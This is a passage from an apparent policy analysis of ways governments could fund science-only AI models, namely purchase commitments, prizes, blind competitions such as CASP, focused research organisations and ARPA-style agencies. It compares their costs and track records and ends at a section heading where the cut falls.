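Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines may have differed in other ways. *Unjournal Evals*, which reports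 outside reviews of the paper, recommends checking how robust the estimates are.

When the donors made their pledge, a vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and others were in late-stage trials. The scheme is therefore decent evidence that a commitment can expand the supply of a product that is almost ready, but much weaker evidence that it can lead to a new one.

Several of the paper's conclusions about design matter for AI:

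- A fund should reward capacity. If Gavi had only offered a subsidy per dose, a sole supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected the entire fund. Building a bigger factory would only have brought the money in sooner.
- A buyer should err on the side of paying too much. By the paper's calculations, a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse to take part, because a refusal could cost many lives. The exact percentage depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.
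- A distant goal needs a market test. A product can meet the specification and still be of little use, so the people who use it should pay part of the price themselves.
- Companies with a nearly finished product have a strong incentive to lobby for a specification that fits it and excludes their rivals.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022), a later paper by the same economists that presents a formal model, also finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. Science-only AI includes products that are close, such as a better flood model, and products that are very distant, such as a system that reasons broadly about science without having learned from ordinary human writing.

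### What a state could buy

A commitment needs an output that a contract can define and somebody other than the seller can check. Scientific AI offers several.

| Output | What the contract could require | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | A stated accuracy against later measurements | The agency that takes the measurements | Weather agencies already make good ones |
| Binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target | A stated strength of attachment | An independent laboratory | A binder is a long way from being a drug |
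| New materials | A sample with stated properties | An independent laboratory that makes it again | Slow, and errors are easy to make, as A-Lab's correction showed |
| Proofs | A formal proof of a listed statement | A computer | Somebody has to choose statements worth proving |

For example, a health ministry could promise $2 million for each of 500 targets to which a model designs a binder, up to $1 billion in total. It would reveal the targets only after the developers had finished training, so that nobody could tune a model to them. If running the model and making the designs cost the developer $100,000 a target, its net reward for all 500 would be $950 million. That is too little for the developer with a $300 million cost and a 30% chance of success, so the ministry would have to offer $2.1 million a target. As in the vaccine scheme, universities could pay a small share of the price for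 each target they nominate, which would discourage them from nominating targets that nobody cares about.

But $2 million is far too much to pay for an ordinary binder, since Biohub's existing model already designs proteins that work against several targets. The ministry would need a much harder specification to justify spending $1 billion. More generally, the outputs that are easiest to specify mostly come from narrow models, which are cheap enough to train that a state can simply fund them with a grant. A system that reads evidence from several sciences and proposes a good hypothesis would be expensive, but nobody knows how to write a contract that defines a good hypothesis. Mathematics is again the exception, because a state could list hard unsolved problems and let a computer check the answers.

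### General-purpose models as rivals

A buyer who pays for an output could get it from any kind of AI system, and the participation condition suggests that it would often come from a general-purpose model. An AI company that has already trained such a model for its other customers only needs to pay for adapting it. If that costs $30 million and has a 30% chance of success, the company would enter for a reward of $100 million. A $1 billion promise intended for science-only developers would be ten times that amount. The company's entry would also raise the reward that a science-only developer needs. In the table above, one rival with the same chance of success raises it from $1 billion to $1.18 billion.

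The state could bar models trained on data about people, but it would need a way to check. It couldn't tell from the output, because a proof looks the same whether it came from a theorem prover or a chatbot. It would do better to buy the model itself and have a public laboratory run it on the laboratory's own offline computers, so that an entrant couldn't secretly consult a chatbot. The laboratory could also test the model for knowledge of people, much as Rathi and Radford tested their filtered models for knowledge of medicine. Verifying the training data is harder, and any state programme with a data restriction would face the same problem.

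American policy currently points away from barring human models. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 RD Priorities Memorandum* (2026) tells agencies to design prizes around "outcome-based goals rather than prescribing specific methods" to attract unusual teams, and a bar on human models looks like a rule about methods. An agency could reply that the absence of a human model is part of the product it wants, as safety is for a vaccine. That seems fair, but the agency would first have to accept the safety argument for excluding human models.

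### Commitments in Britain and the United States

Britain has gone further than the United States, though it has committed to buying chips, not models. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, sets aside £150 million to buy new designs of inference chips, which run trained models. The government had previously announced £100 million, and it plans to spend another £250 million on specialised chips afterwards. It intended to award the £150 million that summer. The chips will go into a new £750 million computer for the AI Research Resource, and DSIT, the British science ministry, expects the first of them to be running in early 2028.

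The commitment is too small to pay for developing a chip. A company with a 30% chance of winning all of it could justify spending at most £45 million, even if making the chips cost nothing. Fractile, one of the British companies the plan describes, raised £165 million from investors in a single round in May 2026. The government is instead offering start-ups a first customer, which they need and whose purchase might persuade others to buy. This works for chips because they have many other buyers, which a science-only model would lack. The chips will also run a chatbot as easily as a protein model, so the scheme doesn't favour science-only AI.

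Britain's other new purchasing scheme is even further from science-only AI. In 2026, the UK government launched the first competitions in a £100 million programme under which public bodies buy research from AI start-ups. Its aims include shortening hospital waiting lists, improving patient care and strengthening security, most of which involve data about people.

US officials have praised pull funding for longer than they have used it for scientific AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was recommending prizes and advance market commitments by April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The executive order that created the Genesis Mission, as published in the Federal Register, told agencies to launch joint "funding opportunities or prize competitions" for AI-driven research if Congress provided the money. The funding that followed was nearly all push funding. The White House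 announcement of more than $5 billion for Genesis mentions no prize or purchase commitment. The Department of Energy's $1.2 billion request for 2027 proposes only to "explore" competitions for quantum computers.

The July 2026 memorandum may change this by asking agencies to expand their use of prizes and to study and pilot other mechanisms, which could include advance market commitments. According to AIP, agencies had 90 days to write plans for carrying out this and other parts of the memorandum, so the plans were due in October. No American agency appears to have offered a purchase commitment for scientific AI yet.

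### What cash prizes have achieved

The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 already lets any federal agency offer prizes, although an agency must notify Congress before offering more than $50 million. In *Science*, a report to the president, Kratsios (2026) argues that pull funding works best "when the goal is clear, but the path to it is not", and that it is poorly suited to open-ended, curiosity-driven research. His main example is the Grand Challenge, a driverless-vehicle race run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The table compares this race with two privately funded prizes, the Ansari X Prize for suborbital spaceflight and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize.

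| Contest | Top prize | Entrants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | $1 million | 15 vehicles in the final | None finished, and the best covered about 7 miles |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | $2 million | 23 vehicles in the final | Five finished a 132-mile desert course |
| Ansari X Prize, 1996 to 2004 | $10 million | 26 teams | One team flew to space twice within two weeks |
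| AI Mathematical Olympiad, first progress prize, 2024 | About $131,000 | More than 1,000 teams | The winner solved 29 of 50 unseen problems |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad, second progress prize, 2025 | About $262,000 | More than 2,000 teams | The winner solved 34 of 50 harder problems |

The DARPA races suggest that a failed contest can still be useful, since the teams had a much better idea of what to fix the following year. Kratsios credits the race with starting an industry. That is roughly right, but the industry took more than a decade and a great deal of private money to develop. He also chose his examples to make the case for prizes, and such lists leave out the contests that everyone has forgotten.

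According to Kratsios, the $10 million spaceflight prize led the competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in total. The White House wants the same effect when it tells agencies to aim for at least three dollars of private investment for each federal dollar. But the participation condition implies that prize money alone can't achieve this. If entrants care only about the cash and judge their chances correctly, their combined spending can't exceed the prize. At a three-to-one ratio, unless entrants are overconfident, at least two-thirds of the return they expect must come from elsewhere, such as fame, later sales or the pleasure of trying. Builders of spacecraft and driverless cars could hope for large markets. A science-only developer could hope for fame, and some scientific contests attract strong teams without any cash, but the hope of fame is unlikely to justify spending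 billions of dollars on computing.

Prizes have paid for small models that are close to science-only AI. In 2024, three students won $700,000 for reading passages of the Herculaneum scrolls, which are too badly burnt to unroll. They trained a model to detect ink in X-ray scans of the scrolls. Kratsios points out that experienced archaeologists had not managed to read these passages.

The mathematics prize is a closer match to what a state might offer, and its results support the worry about general-purpose models. XTX Markets, a trading firm, set it up in 2023 with $10 million and reserved half for the first openly shared model to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers ran each entry on their own modest hardware, so nobody could use a commercial chatbot during the test. But both progress prizes went to teams that started from language models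 released by Chinese companies, and neither winner had to account for what those models had learned about people. The hardware limit also helped small teams compete, but a contest like this can't test whether a much larger model would do better.

### Credibility, cash flow and duplicated effort

Developers may doubt that a government will pay several years later, perhaps under a different party. The usual answer is for the government to sign an enforceable contract and set the money aside. American prize law already does part of this, since an agency can't announce a prize until Congress has provided the money or a donor has promised it in writing. But the money then sits idle. A $1 billion prize would tie up about a ninth of a year's budget at the National Science Foundation, and with a single entrant it would have a 70% chance of going unclaimed. The advance market commitments in the White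 House memorandum would be weaker promises, and a developer would be unwise to borrow $300 million against them, because they would be "subject to available appropriations" and both chambers of Congress have just rejected the main Genesis request.

Small teams face a different problem: they have to pay staff and rent chips long before any reward arrives. If investors want 15% a year and the work takes three years, the $300 million project needs a reward of $1.52 billion instead of $1 billion. Kremer and colleagues reply that pull funding was always meant to supplement push funding, and that the Serum Institute's vaccine also received substantial push funding. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim review that scheme and the American purchases of Covid-19 vaccines in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. They also see great promise in such commitments but conclude that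 other measures are needed alongside them.

Grants and pull funding are easy to combine. If a grant covers half of the $300 million, the developer needs a reward of only $500 million, and the state's expected cost is still $300 million. But officials must then choose whom to fund, which pull funding was supposed to avoid. For narrow models, the grants could be small. Sovereign AI, the British unit behind the £100 million purchasing scheme, expects most of its contracts to be worth £1 million to £3 million, and the final training run for a model the size of Evo 2 would cost about $1.7 million. At frontier scale, probably only the large companies that already sell general-purpose models could wait years for payment.

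A contest also leads several teams to do much the same work. With three entrants, the developers spend $900 million to produce what may be a single useful model. This duplication can be justified because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, and having three entrants raises the chance of at least one success from 30% to 66%. The second entrant adds 21 percentage points for its $300 million, which makes sense if the model is worth more than about $1.4 billion to society. The third adds 15 points, which makes sense only above about $2 billion. These figures assume that the teams' chances are independent. If they all train on the same public data, they will tend to fail for the same reasons, and each extra team will add less than the table shows. A state could limit the waste by running a cheap qualifying round and inviting only two or three teams with different approaches to continue.

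## Blind prediction competitions

A government can also fund a fair test of scientific models and leave others to build the models. The best-known test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), in which research groups predict unpublished protein structures. It has run every two years since 1994 and offers no prize money. AlphaFold became well known through its results there, and several newer competitions are modelled on it.

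### How CASP works

Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's structure tell the CASP organisers first. The organisers post the protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain, and teams submit predicted structures before the real one becomes public. Researchers used to test their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions towards the known answer even when researchers are careful.

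Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. The rules in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) bar assessors from competing in the parts they judge, and bar competitors from contacting assessors. Every team must describe its method, and teams that don't can't speak at the conference where the groups discuss the results. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets.

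The main score for a single protein is GDT (Global Distance Test), which runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and compares the positions of the alpha carbons. Each amino acid has one alpha carbon, so together they trace the path of the chain. If *P*₁ is the largest percentage of them that fits within 1 ångström of the true positions, *P*₂ the largest percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on, then

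GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

An ångström is roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. A prediction with 40% of its alpha carbons within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 96% within 8 would score 69. Local mistakes have a limited effect on the score. If a team gets a protein right except for a loose tail that points the wrong way, the average distance between the predicted and actual structures could be large, but only the tail would lower the GDT score.

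### From stagnation to a plateau

Until 2020, scores generally stayed between the 30s and the 50s, according to Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. That is fair for the hard proteins, but predictors did much better when a protein had a close relative of known structure. The first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 dominated CASP14 two years later, when the median GDT of the best prediction for each target passed 90. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts the first version's accuracy at up to 60% and AlphaFold 2's at almost 90%.

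In 2022, teams adapted AlphaFold to complexes, in which several proteins fit together, and the scores for those rose sharply too. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who run CASP, report almost no further gain for single proteins in 2024 in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025). They think most predictions are now as close to the measurements as measurement error allows.

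Other problems in the 2024 round were far from solved:

- Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.
- Teams did poorly at predicting how strongly drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured ones (Kendall's tau), which means that they put a random pair of molecules in the right order about 71% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.
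- For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, neural networks did no better than older methods. Both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

The organisers responded by focusing CASP17, held in 2026, on the kinds of structure that neural networks still get wrong, such as antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, and very large proteins. Groups discussed the results in Rome around the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result. The information came from the supercomputer centre itself, and the report gives rankings without scores, so it doesn't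 show whether the field has left the plateau.

### Who pays for CASP

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has paid for CASP's central operations through a grant to the University of California, Davis. The money pays for registration, collecting targets, analysing submissions and maintaining the software. According to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the grant was worth $638,990 in fiscal year 2024, less than the average small Genesis award. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million.

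Nearly all other costs fall outside the competition's budget. At the Protein Data Bank's average cost of $100,000 a structure, measuring the 101 targets in 2024 would have cost about $10 million, but laboratories were already measuring them for their own research. The competing teams pay for their own staff and computing.

NIH's record gives 31 May 2025 as the project's end date. The organisers still opened registration for CASP17 ten months later, and by June 2026 the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* listed 269 groups. The competition's website still names NIH's institute for general medical sciences as its sponsor. It is unclear whether NIH renewed the grant, extended the old one or left the organisers to find money elsewhere. For more than a decade, a competition that the whole field uses has depended on one ordinary research grant, which its organisers have to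 keep renewing.

### What produced AlphaFold

AlphaFold needed known structures to learn from, protein sequences to compare, a goal to aim at, and people and computers to do the work.

| Input | Who paid | Could rivals use it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank | Mostly public agencies and charities | Yes |
| Sequences of related proteins | Mostly public agencies and universities | Yes |
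| CASP's targets and scores | NIH, and the laboratories that supplied structures | Yes |
| DeepMind's staff and computers | Google's parent company | No |

The sequences matter because they contain evidence about a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match, so a program that compares the same protein across many species can work out which parts are close together. Martin Steinegger, an academic biologist, suggested that DeepMind use a large database of sequences, many of them from organisms in environmental samples.

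DeepMind differed from the academic groups only in its staff and computers, which suggests that these determined who made the breakthrough and when. But an input that all the groups shared could still have been essential. The best evidence on whether one was comes from problems where a shared input is missing.

RNA is the most useful case, because it had blind tests and neural networks but few known structures. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason that the networks fail, though they acknowledge that RNA may also be a harder problem. Antibodies have a similar shortage of useful sequence data. An antibody and its target don't evolve together over millions of years, so their sequences reveal little about how they fit together, and predicting that fit has been one of the hardest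 categories for AlphaFold's successors.

More data also seems to help where structures are scarce. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relaying a report in *Nature*, describes a group of drug companies that trained the open model OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures. The resulting model was markedly better than models trained only on public data. The claim that the data made AlphaFold possible therefore looks strong, but it doesn't explain why academic groups with the same data didn't build a comparable model first.

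Whether CASP was the catalyst is harder to test. The UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold* credits CASP with a "pivotal role" in AlphaFold's development and validation, but the centre hosts the competition. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* makes the milder claim that CASP "arguably guided" research in the field.

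CASP may have helped in two ways. John Moult, who co-founded it, told Chen that clear scores made researchers drop fashionable ideas they would otherwise have pursued for years. The competition may also have drawn DeepMind to the problem. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president there, has said the company's strategy for nine years was to work on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and CASP offered a goal with a score attached. DeepMind could have tested AlphaFold privately on newly released structures, much as the weather teams held back a year of data, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the result.

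The data were probably indispensable to AlphaFold, and DeepMind's money and staff brought it forward by some years. CASP probably contributed less, but it was very cheap. At the 2024 rate, NIH funding for every year from 2012 to 2025 would total about $8 million, while replacing the Protein Data Bank would cost roughly $25 billion. CASP would have been worth the money even if it had brought AlphaFold forward by only a few months. A government would probably be disappointed by a similar contest in a field without a comparable archive.

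A competition also can't make a company stay in the field. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first kept the trained weights private, partly because a sister company wanted to use the model to develop drugs. In 2026, it broke up the AlphaFold team and moved some of the staff to its general-purpose Gemini models, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. The field has therefore lost the team behind its main tool, since most of the methods in the 2024 round relied on some version of AlphaFold.

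OpenFold is the obvious replacement. Mohammed AlQuraishi, now at Columbia University, co-founded it in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold openly, and it releases its training data and code as well as its models. Drug companies that didn't want to depend on Google provided the millions of dollars' worth of computing it needed, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. In return, they get early access and a say in the research priorities. A state could easily afford to pay for the computing instead, but a competition with a budget like CASP's could not.

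### Other competitions

**Protein function.** CASP inspired CAFA, according to Bigler (2021). In CAFA, teams predict what a protein does from its sequence. The organisers release sequences of proteins whose functions are not fully known, wait several months, and score the predictions for the proteins that biologists have studied in the meantime. This costs little because the answers come from other people's papers, but those answers are incomplete. If a team correctly predicts that a protein helps to repair DNA and nobody has done that experiment, the prediction counts as a mistake. Teams can also gain points easily by predicting broad labels, such as "binds to something", that are true of most proteins. The organisers therefore compare entries with a simple baseline that gives every protein the most common labels. By the third round, published in 2019, predictions had improved slightly for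 two of the three kinds of label and not at all for the third.

**Drug candidates.** In CACHE, the organisers choose a protein linked to a disease, and teams nominate compounds they think will attach to it. The organisers then buy and test the compounds. In the first challenge, 23 teams nominated 1,955 compounds for a protein involved in Parkinson's disease. In the first test, 73 of them attached to the protein, mostly weakly. After a second round of nominations, two different tests confirmed seven chemical families. CACHE is hard to game because nobody has the answer in advance. But scoring is expensive because the organisers must pay for every compound, so they can run only a few targets, and one target is not enough to tell a good method from a lucky one.

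**Virtual cells.** The Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025. Teams predict how switching off a gene changes the activity of a human cell's other genes. Arc measured the effects for 300 genes, gave the teams 150 to train on, used 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 hidden for the final ranking. The hidden set matters because a team could submit many versions of a model to the leaderboard and keep whichever happened to suit those 50 genes. Scoring is a bigger problem, because biologists don't agree on what a good prediction of a cell looks like. Arc combined several measures, so a team can do well by sacrificing one to raise the others.

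CASP has a milder version of this problem. The top groups in 2024 beat the standard AlphaFold programs mainly by preparing the inputs more carefully, generating very many candidate structures and choosing well among them. This engineering is useful, but CASP ends up rewarding teams for getting more out of an existing method, and a new idea that starts out worse will rank low.

### When a competition works

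A blind competition works well when hidden answers appear steadily, scoring them is cheap, and one number captures most of what matters. Protein structure met all three conditions for 25 years, and so does weather. Other sciences fail at least one of them:

- **Climate.** A forecast for 2060 can't receive a score until 2060, and there is only one Earth to score it on.
- **Particle physics.** New accelerators arrive decades apart, so a contest to predict their discoveries would have very few rounds.
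- **Drug effectiveness.** The answers come from clinical trials, which take years and can cost tens of millions of dollars each.
- **New materials.** Testing is slow, and a failed attempt to make a predicted material may mean only that the recipe was wrong.
- **Moving proteins.** Many proteins switch between shapes, and a predicted shape that matches no measurement may be one that nobody has observed yet. In one 2024 test, the predictions that best fitted one kind of measurement ranked poorly on another.

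A government can sometimes create the targets that a blind competition needs. Britain's OpenBind project, for example, could hold back some of its new structures as targets, so the same funding would produce both training data and a test.

Competitions can't pay for a frontier-scale model, because entrants bear the cost of building it and organisers provide only the test. They are better suited to showing whether a narrow model beats a general-purpose one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claimed that its latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of its protein tests, although predicting a complete structure was still a clear weakness. These are the company's own tests, so a blind round would be a better check.

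If general-purpose models catch up with science-only ones, a contest judged only on accuracy will reward them just as a prize would. CASP's organisers already refuse to recognise teams that don't describe their methods, so they could ask each team to declare its training data and rank the science-only entries separately. This would cost almost nothing, though the declarations would be hard to check.

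## Focused research organisations and ARPA-style agencies

Blind competitions need new measurements as hidden answers, and scientific models need far more of them for training. In many fields no organisation is responsible for producing these measurements, but a government can fund a new one to do it. Two designs have attracted most of the interest. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit that exists for a few years to reach one technical goal, with a full-time team and a fixed budget, and then gives away what it has made. An ARPA-style agency, modelled on DARPA, gives a programme manager a budget and the power to choose, redirect and stop projects that other people carry out.

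### How a focused research organisation works

The idea of focused research organisations dates from 2020. In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 comment article in *Nature*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues proposed giving each organisation $20 million to $100 million and about five years to reach a goal that outsiders could check, such as making an instrument ten times sharper or collecting a set amount of data. The argument for them is that university researchers gain little from large team projects that may not lead to publications, and companies can't profit from something that everyone can use for free, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. The same funding gap affects scientific models.

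Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up such organisations. Marblestone and Gamick (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Convergent asks scientists which missing tool or dataset is holding back their field, and drops any idea that a university, company or government laboratory could already pursue.
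2. It finds founders and funders for a team of 10 to 30 full-time staff, with $20 million to $50 million for three to seven years. It tries to raise most of the money at the start, because raising more halfway through is difficult.
3. The team works through milestones, including points at which it may abandon the project.
4. The team releases its product and recruits users for it.
5. When the term ends, the product moves to a permanent home.

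Convergent at first copied DARPA's practice of setting numerical goals years ahead, but its teams couldn't forecast the right goals that early. The teams now keep one overall aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. This suits AI better than fixed targets like the exascale project's, although it gives auditors less to check.

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for almost a dozen organisations, according to its *About us* page. That is roughly $35 million per organisation. Most of the funders are foundations and wealthy individuals, though the list includes NOAA and ARPA-E, the energy department's version of DARPA.

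### Tools and data for scientific AI

Lean is the product that matters most for science-only AI. It is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and the Lean FRO has developed it since July 2023. A small core program checks every proof, and other programs can independently check it again (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). This checking is part of the reason that science-only AI could most easily grow to frontier scale in mathematics. But Lean is free to everyone, so it also helps the general-purpose models that already lead in mathematics.

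Most of the other organisations produce measurements or ways to make them cheaper:

| Organisation | What it makes | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples at once through protein analysis | More data on which proteins cells contain |
| E11 Bio | Imaging that aims to make mapping a brain's wiring 100 times cheaper | Models of how brains are wired |
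| EvE Bio | A map of how drugs act on the body's proteins | Predicting a drug's effects |
| Echo Labs, in Britain | Measurements and models of ecosystems | Ecological forecasts |
| Meridial, in Britain | Microscopes that track connections in the brains of living animals | Models of how brains change |

A focused research organisation can still work on modelling people. Convergent Research says one of its organisations aims to build "machine-executable models of the human mind". If it succeeded, the result would be a human model in nearly the literal sense.

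It is hard to judge how well the organisations have done, because the fullest account comes from Convergent's founders and the first organisations are only now reaching the end of their terms. Lean was also ten years old when its FRO began, so not all of its success is due to the FRO. Marblestone and Gamick say that recruitment, an early worry, has not been an obstacle, although they still struggle to compete with technology companies for some highly paid posts. This matters because a state would probably need those people to build a large AI model.

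### How an ARPA-style agency works

An ARPA-style agency hires scientists and engineers for a few years as programme managers. Each manager picks a technical problem, persuades the director to fund work on it, and invites teams from universities and companies to compete. The teams' contracts include numerical goals, and if one team falls behind, the manager can end its contract and give the money to a team with a better approach. Towards the end of the project, the manager looks for a company or public agency to take over the results. The agency needs no laboratories of its own, and a project doesn't have to satisfy a committee of rival scientists.

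In his July 2026 report, Kratsios praises this model for letting individual managers make "bold bets", and the White House wants more agencies that use it. Supporters usually cite DARPA's record, above all the ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet. As with prizes, it is hard to tell from a list of successes how often the method fails. DARPA also has a ready customer in the armed forces, and most civilian sciences have no such customer.

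ARPA-E offers a better test because economists can compare the companies it funded with others. In 2020, Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 clean-energy start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with rejected applicants and other similar start-ups. The funded companies patented more than both groups. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other start-ups. The sample was small and came from a single year, and the agency may have chosen the stronger applicants. Still, the study suggests that the ARPA approach is better at producing inventions than at finding buyers for them, and a science-only AI model would have a serious shortage of buyers. ARPA-E and ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health, now employ staff to help inventions reach users.

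ARIA, Britain's ARPA-style agency, also funds focused research organisations (FROs). Its programme directors choose broad fields, and in 2025 it invited proposals for FROs within them. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five joined a six-month residency run with Convergent Research. In April 2026, Convergent announced that ARIA would fund two of the resulting organisations, with an initial £14 million for Meridial and £7 million for Echo Labs. Another British FRO, Bind Research, has initial support from a separate government scheme. It works on proteins that have no fixed shape, which are difficult for structure-prediction models.

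ARIA also funds AI safety directly through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched to develop mathematical models of a system's surroundings and proofs that an AI's actions stay within agreed limits. It has since shifted the programme's emphasis towards mathematical tools that others can use. The programme's approach to safety differs from leaving out data about people, but it shows that an ARPA-style agency can act on a safety argument that a large ministry would probably ignore. However, ARIA's projects to build AI scientists mostly depend on general-purpose language models.

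ARPA-H, the American health research agency, has a programme called the Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR), which expects applicants to combine several kinds of technical expertise, according to the agency's *IGoR Teaming Profiles*. The name suggests an AI that proposes or carries out research. Because ARPA-H's purpose is to improve people's health, it has little reason to insist on restricting such an AI's training data.

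### X-Labs

The US government's largest plan of this kind belongs to the National Science Foundation. The agency previewed it in December 2025 as Tech Labs, renamed it X-Labs, and in May 2026 announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years, according to NSF. X-Labs resembles a set of publicly funded FROs, with some of DARPA's control over payments:

| Phase | Length | Maximum funding per team |
|---|---|---|
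| 0, preparation | 9 to 12 months | $1.5 million |
| 1, main work | 24 to 36 months | $50 million a year |
| 2, refinement or spin-off | Variable | Not fixed in advance |

Before each new phase, NSF officials decide whether a team may continue. NSF pays only after accepting a milestone the team has documented, so a team that fails early costs the public much less than a failed three-year grant would. A team must be independent of any parent institution by the main phase. It must be able to make decisions in "days not weeks", control its own hiring and spending, and own its inventions.

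Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, enough for only three teams at the maximum award. NSF will probably give most teams less or rely on Congress for more money.

By late November 2026, NSF had announced five topics but listed no awards. The topic closest to science-only AI is "From Sequence to Function", which, judging by its name, is about predicting what a gene or protein does from its sequence. Another is AI for physical systems, with proposals due on 7 January 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* reports that NSF will reject proposals that merely put a language model in charge of an off-the-shelf robot. This rule excludes unoriginal work but does not exclude models of people. The topic is also broader than science-only AI, since it includes interfaces between people and robots, along with uses in healthcare and defence.

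The rules also make X-Labs a poor fit for funding data and computing power, the two things that science-only AI most needs. Teams must produce more than papers and datasets, so a laboratory set up only to collect measurements would not qualify, and a proposal's main focus cannot be a data centre. A team could build a narrow model, though, and NSF lists AI for protein structure prediction among its examples of successful platform technologies.

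### What tens of millions of dollars can buy

If an average Convergent organisation spent all of its $35 million renting chips at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would get 14 million GPU-hours, or about 6% of what the example run needs. An X-Lab that received the maximum funding for three years could buy 28% of what the run needs, with nothing left for staff. But either could easily afford a final run the size of Evo 2's and spend the rest on people and data.

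The larger agencies also spread their money across many programmes. DARPA has about $4 billion a year and about 250 programmes, an average of roughly $16 million each. Its director could fund one frontier-scale model, but only by cancelling a great many other projects, and the agency's main purpose is to make many separate bets.

Several FROs could instead share out the work of supplying data to a larger model. For $200 million, a government could give $40 million each to five organisations:

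- One would measure how small molecules attach to proteins.
- One would make and test new materials, and publish the failures.
- One would run chemical simulations.
- One would translate mathematics into Lean.
- One would record, step by step, how robots carry out experiments.

They would need to agree on formats and units at the start. A public computing centre would then train one model on everything they produced.

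The measurements would improve narrow models a great deal, but they would supply only a tiny fraction of the data for a frontier-scale training run. By the usual rule, training a trillion-parameter model with 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 117 trillion tokens. Britain's OpenBind project hopes to measure 500,000 protein structures. At around 400 amino acids each, that is 200 million tokens, nearly 600,000 times fewer than the run would need. A measured token may be worth far more than a token of web text, but not 600,000 times more. Only the simulation and mathematics organisations could produce enough data, because computers can keep generating it.

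Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps of the right size for an FRO. Filling them all at $20 million to $50 million each would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, about what one frontier-scale model might cost to develop. The estimate comes from people who set up such organisations, and some of the gaps have nothing to do with AI. Even so, a science ministry that could afford only one would do better to fill the gaps. A failed team would waste at most $50 million, and the datasets the other teams produced would still be useful when the model was out of date.

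### When the term ends

Before its money runs out, an FRO has to decide who will take over its product. Marblestone and Gamick describe three options: a permanent foundation, a public agency or a company. The Lean FRO aims to make Lean self-supporting by the end of its five-year mission in mid-2028.

The choice of institution matters a great deal for data. An organisation set up for five years could start an archive like the Protein Data Bank but couldn't maintain it for decades. A company could take over the archive, but would have a reason to charge for new data or sell early access to developers of general-purpose models. A public agency is the safest option, though it would have to find money for the archive's upkeep every year, as CASP's organisers have had to do.

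A team can hand over a finished model by publishing its weights, but the organisation's most valuable asset may be the people who know how to build the next version. If they leave when the organisation's term ends, the state will have to recruit again, probably against richer employers.

### Whether a charter keeps a system to science

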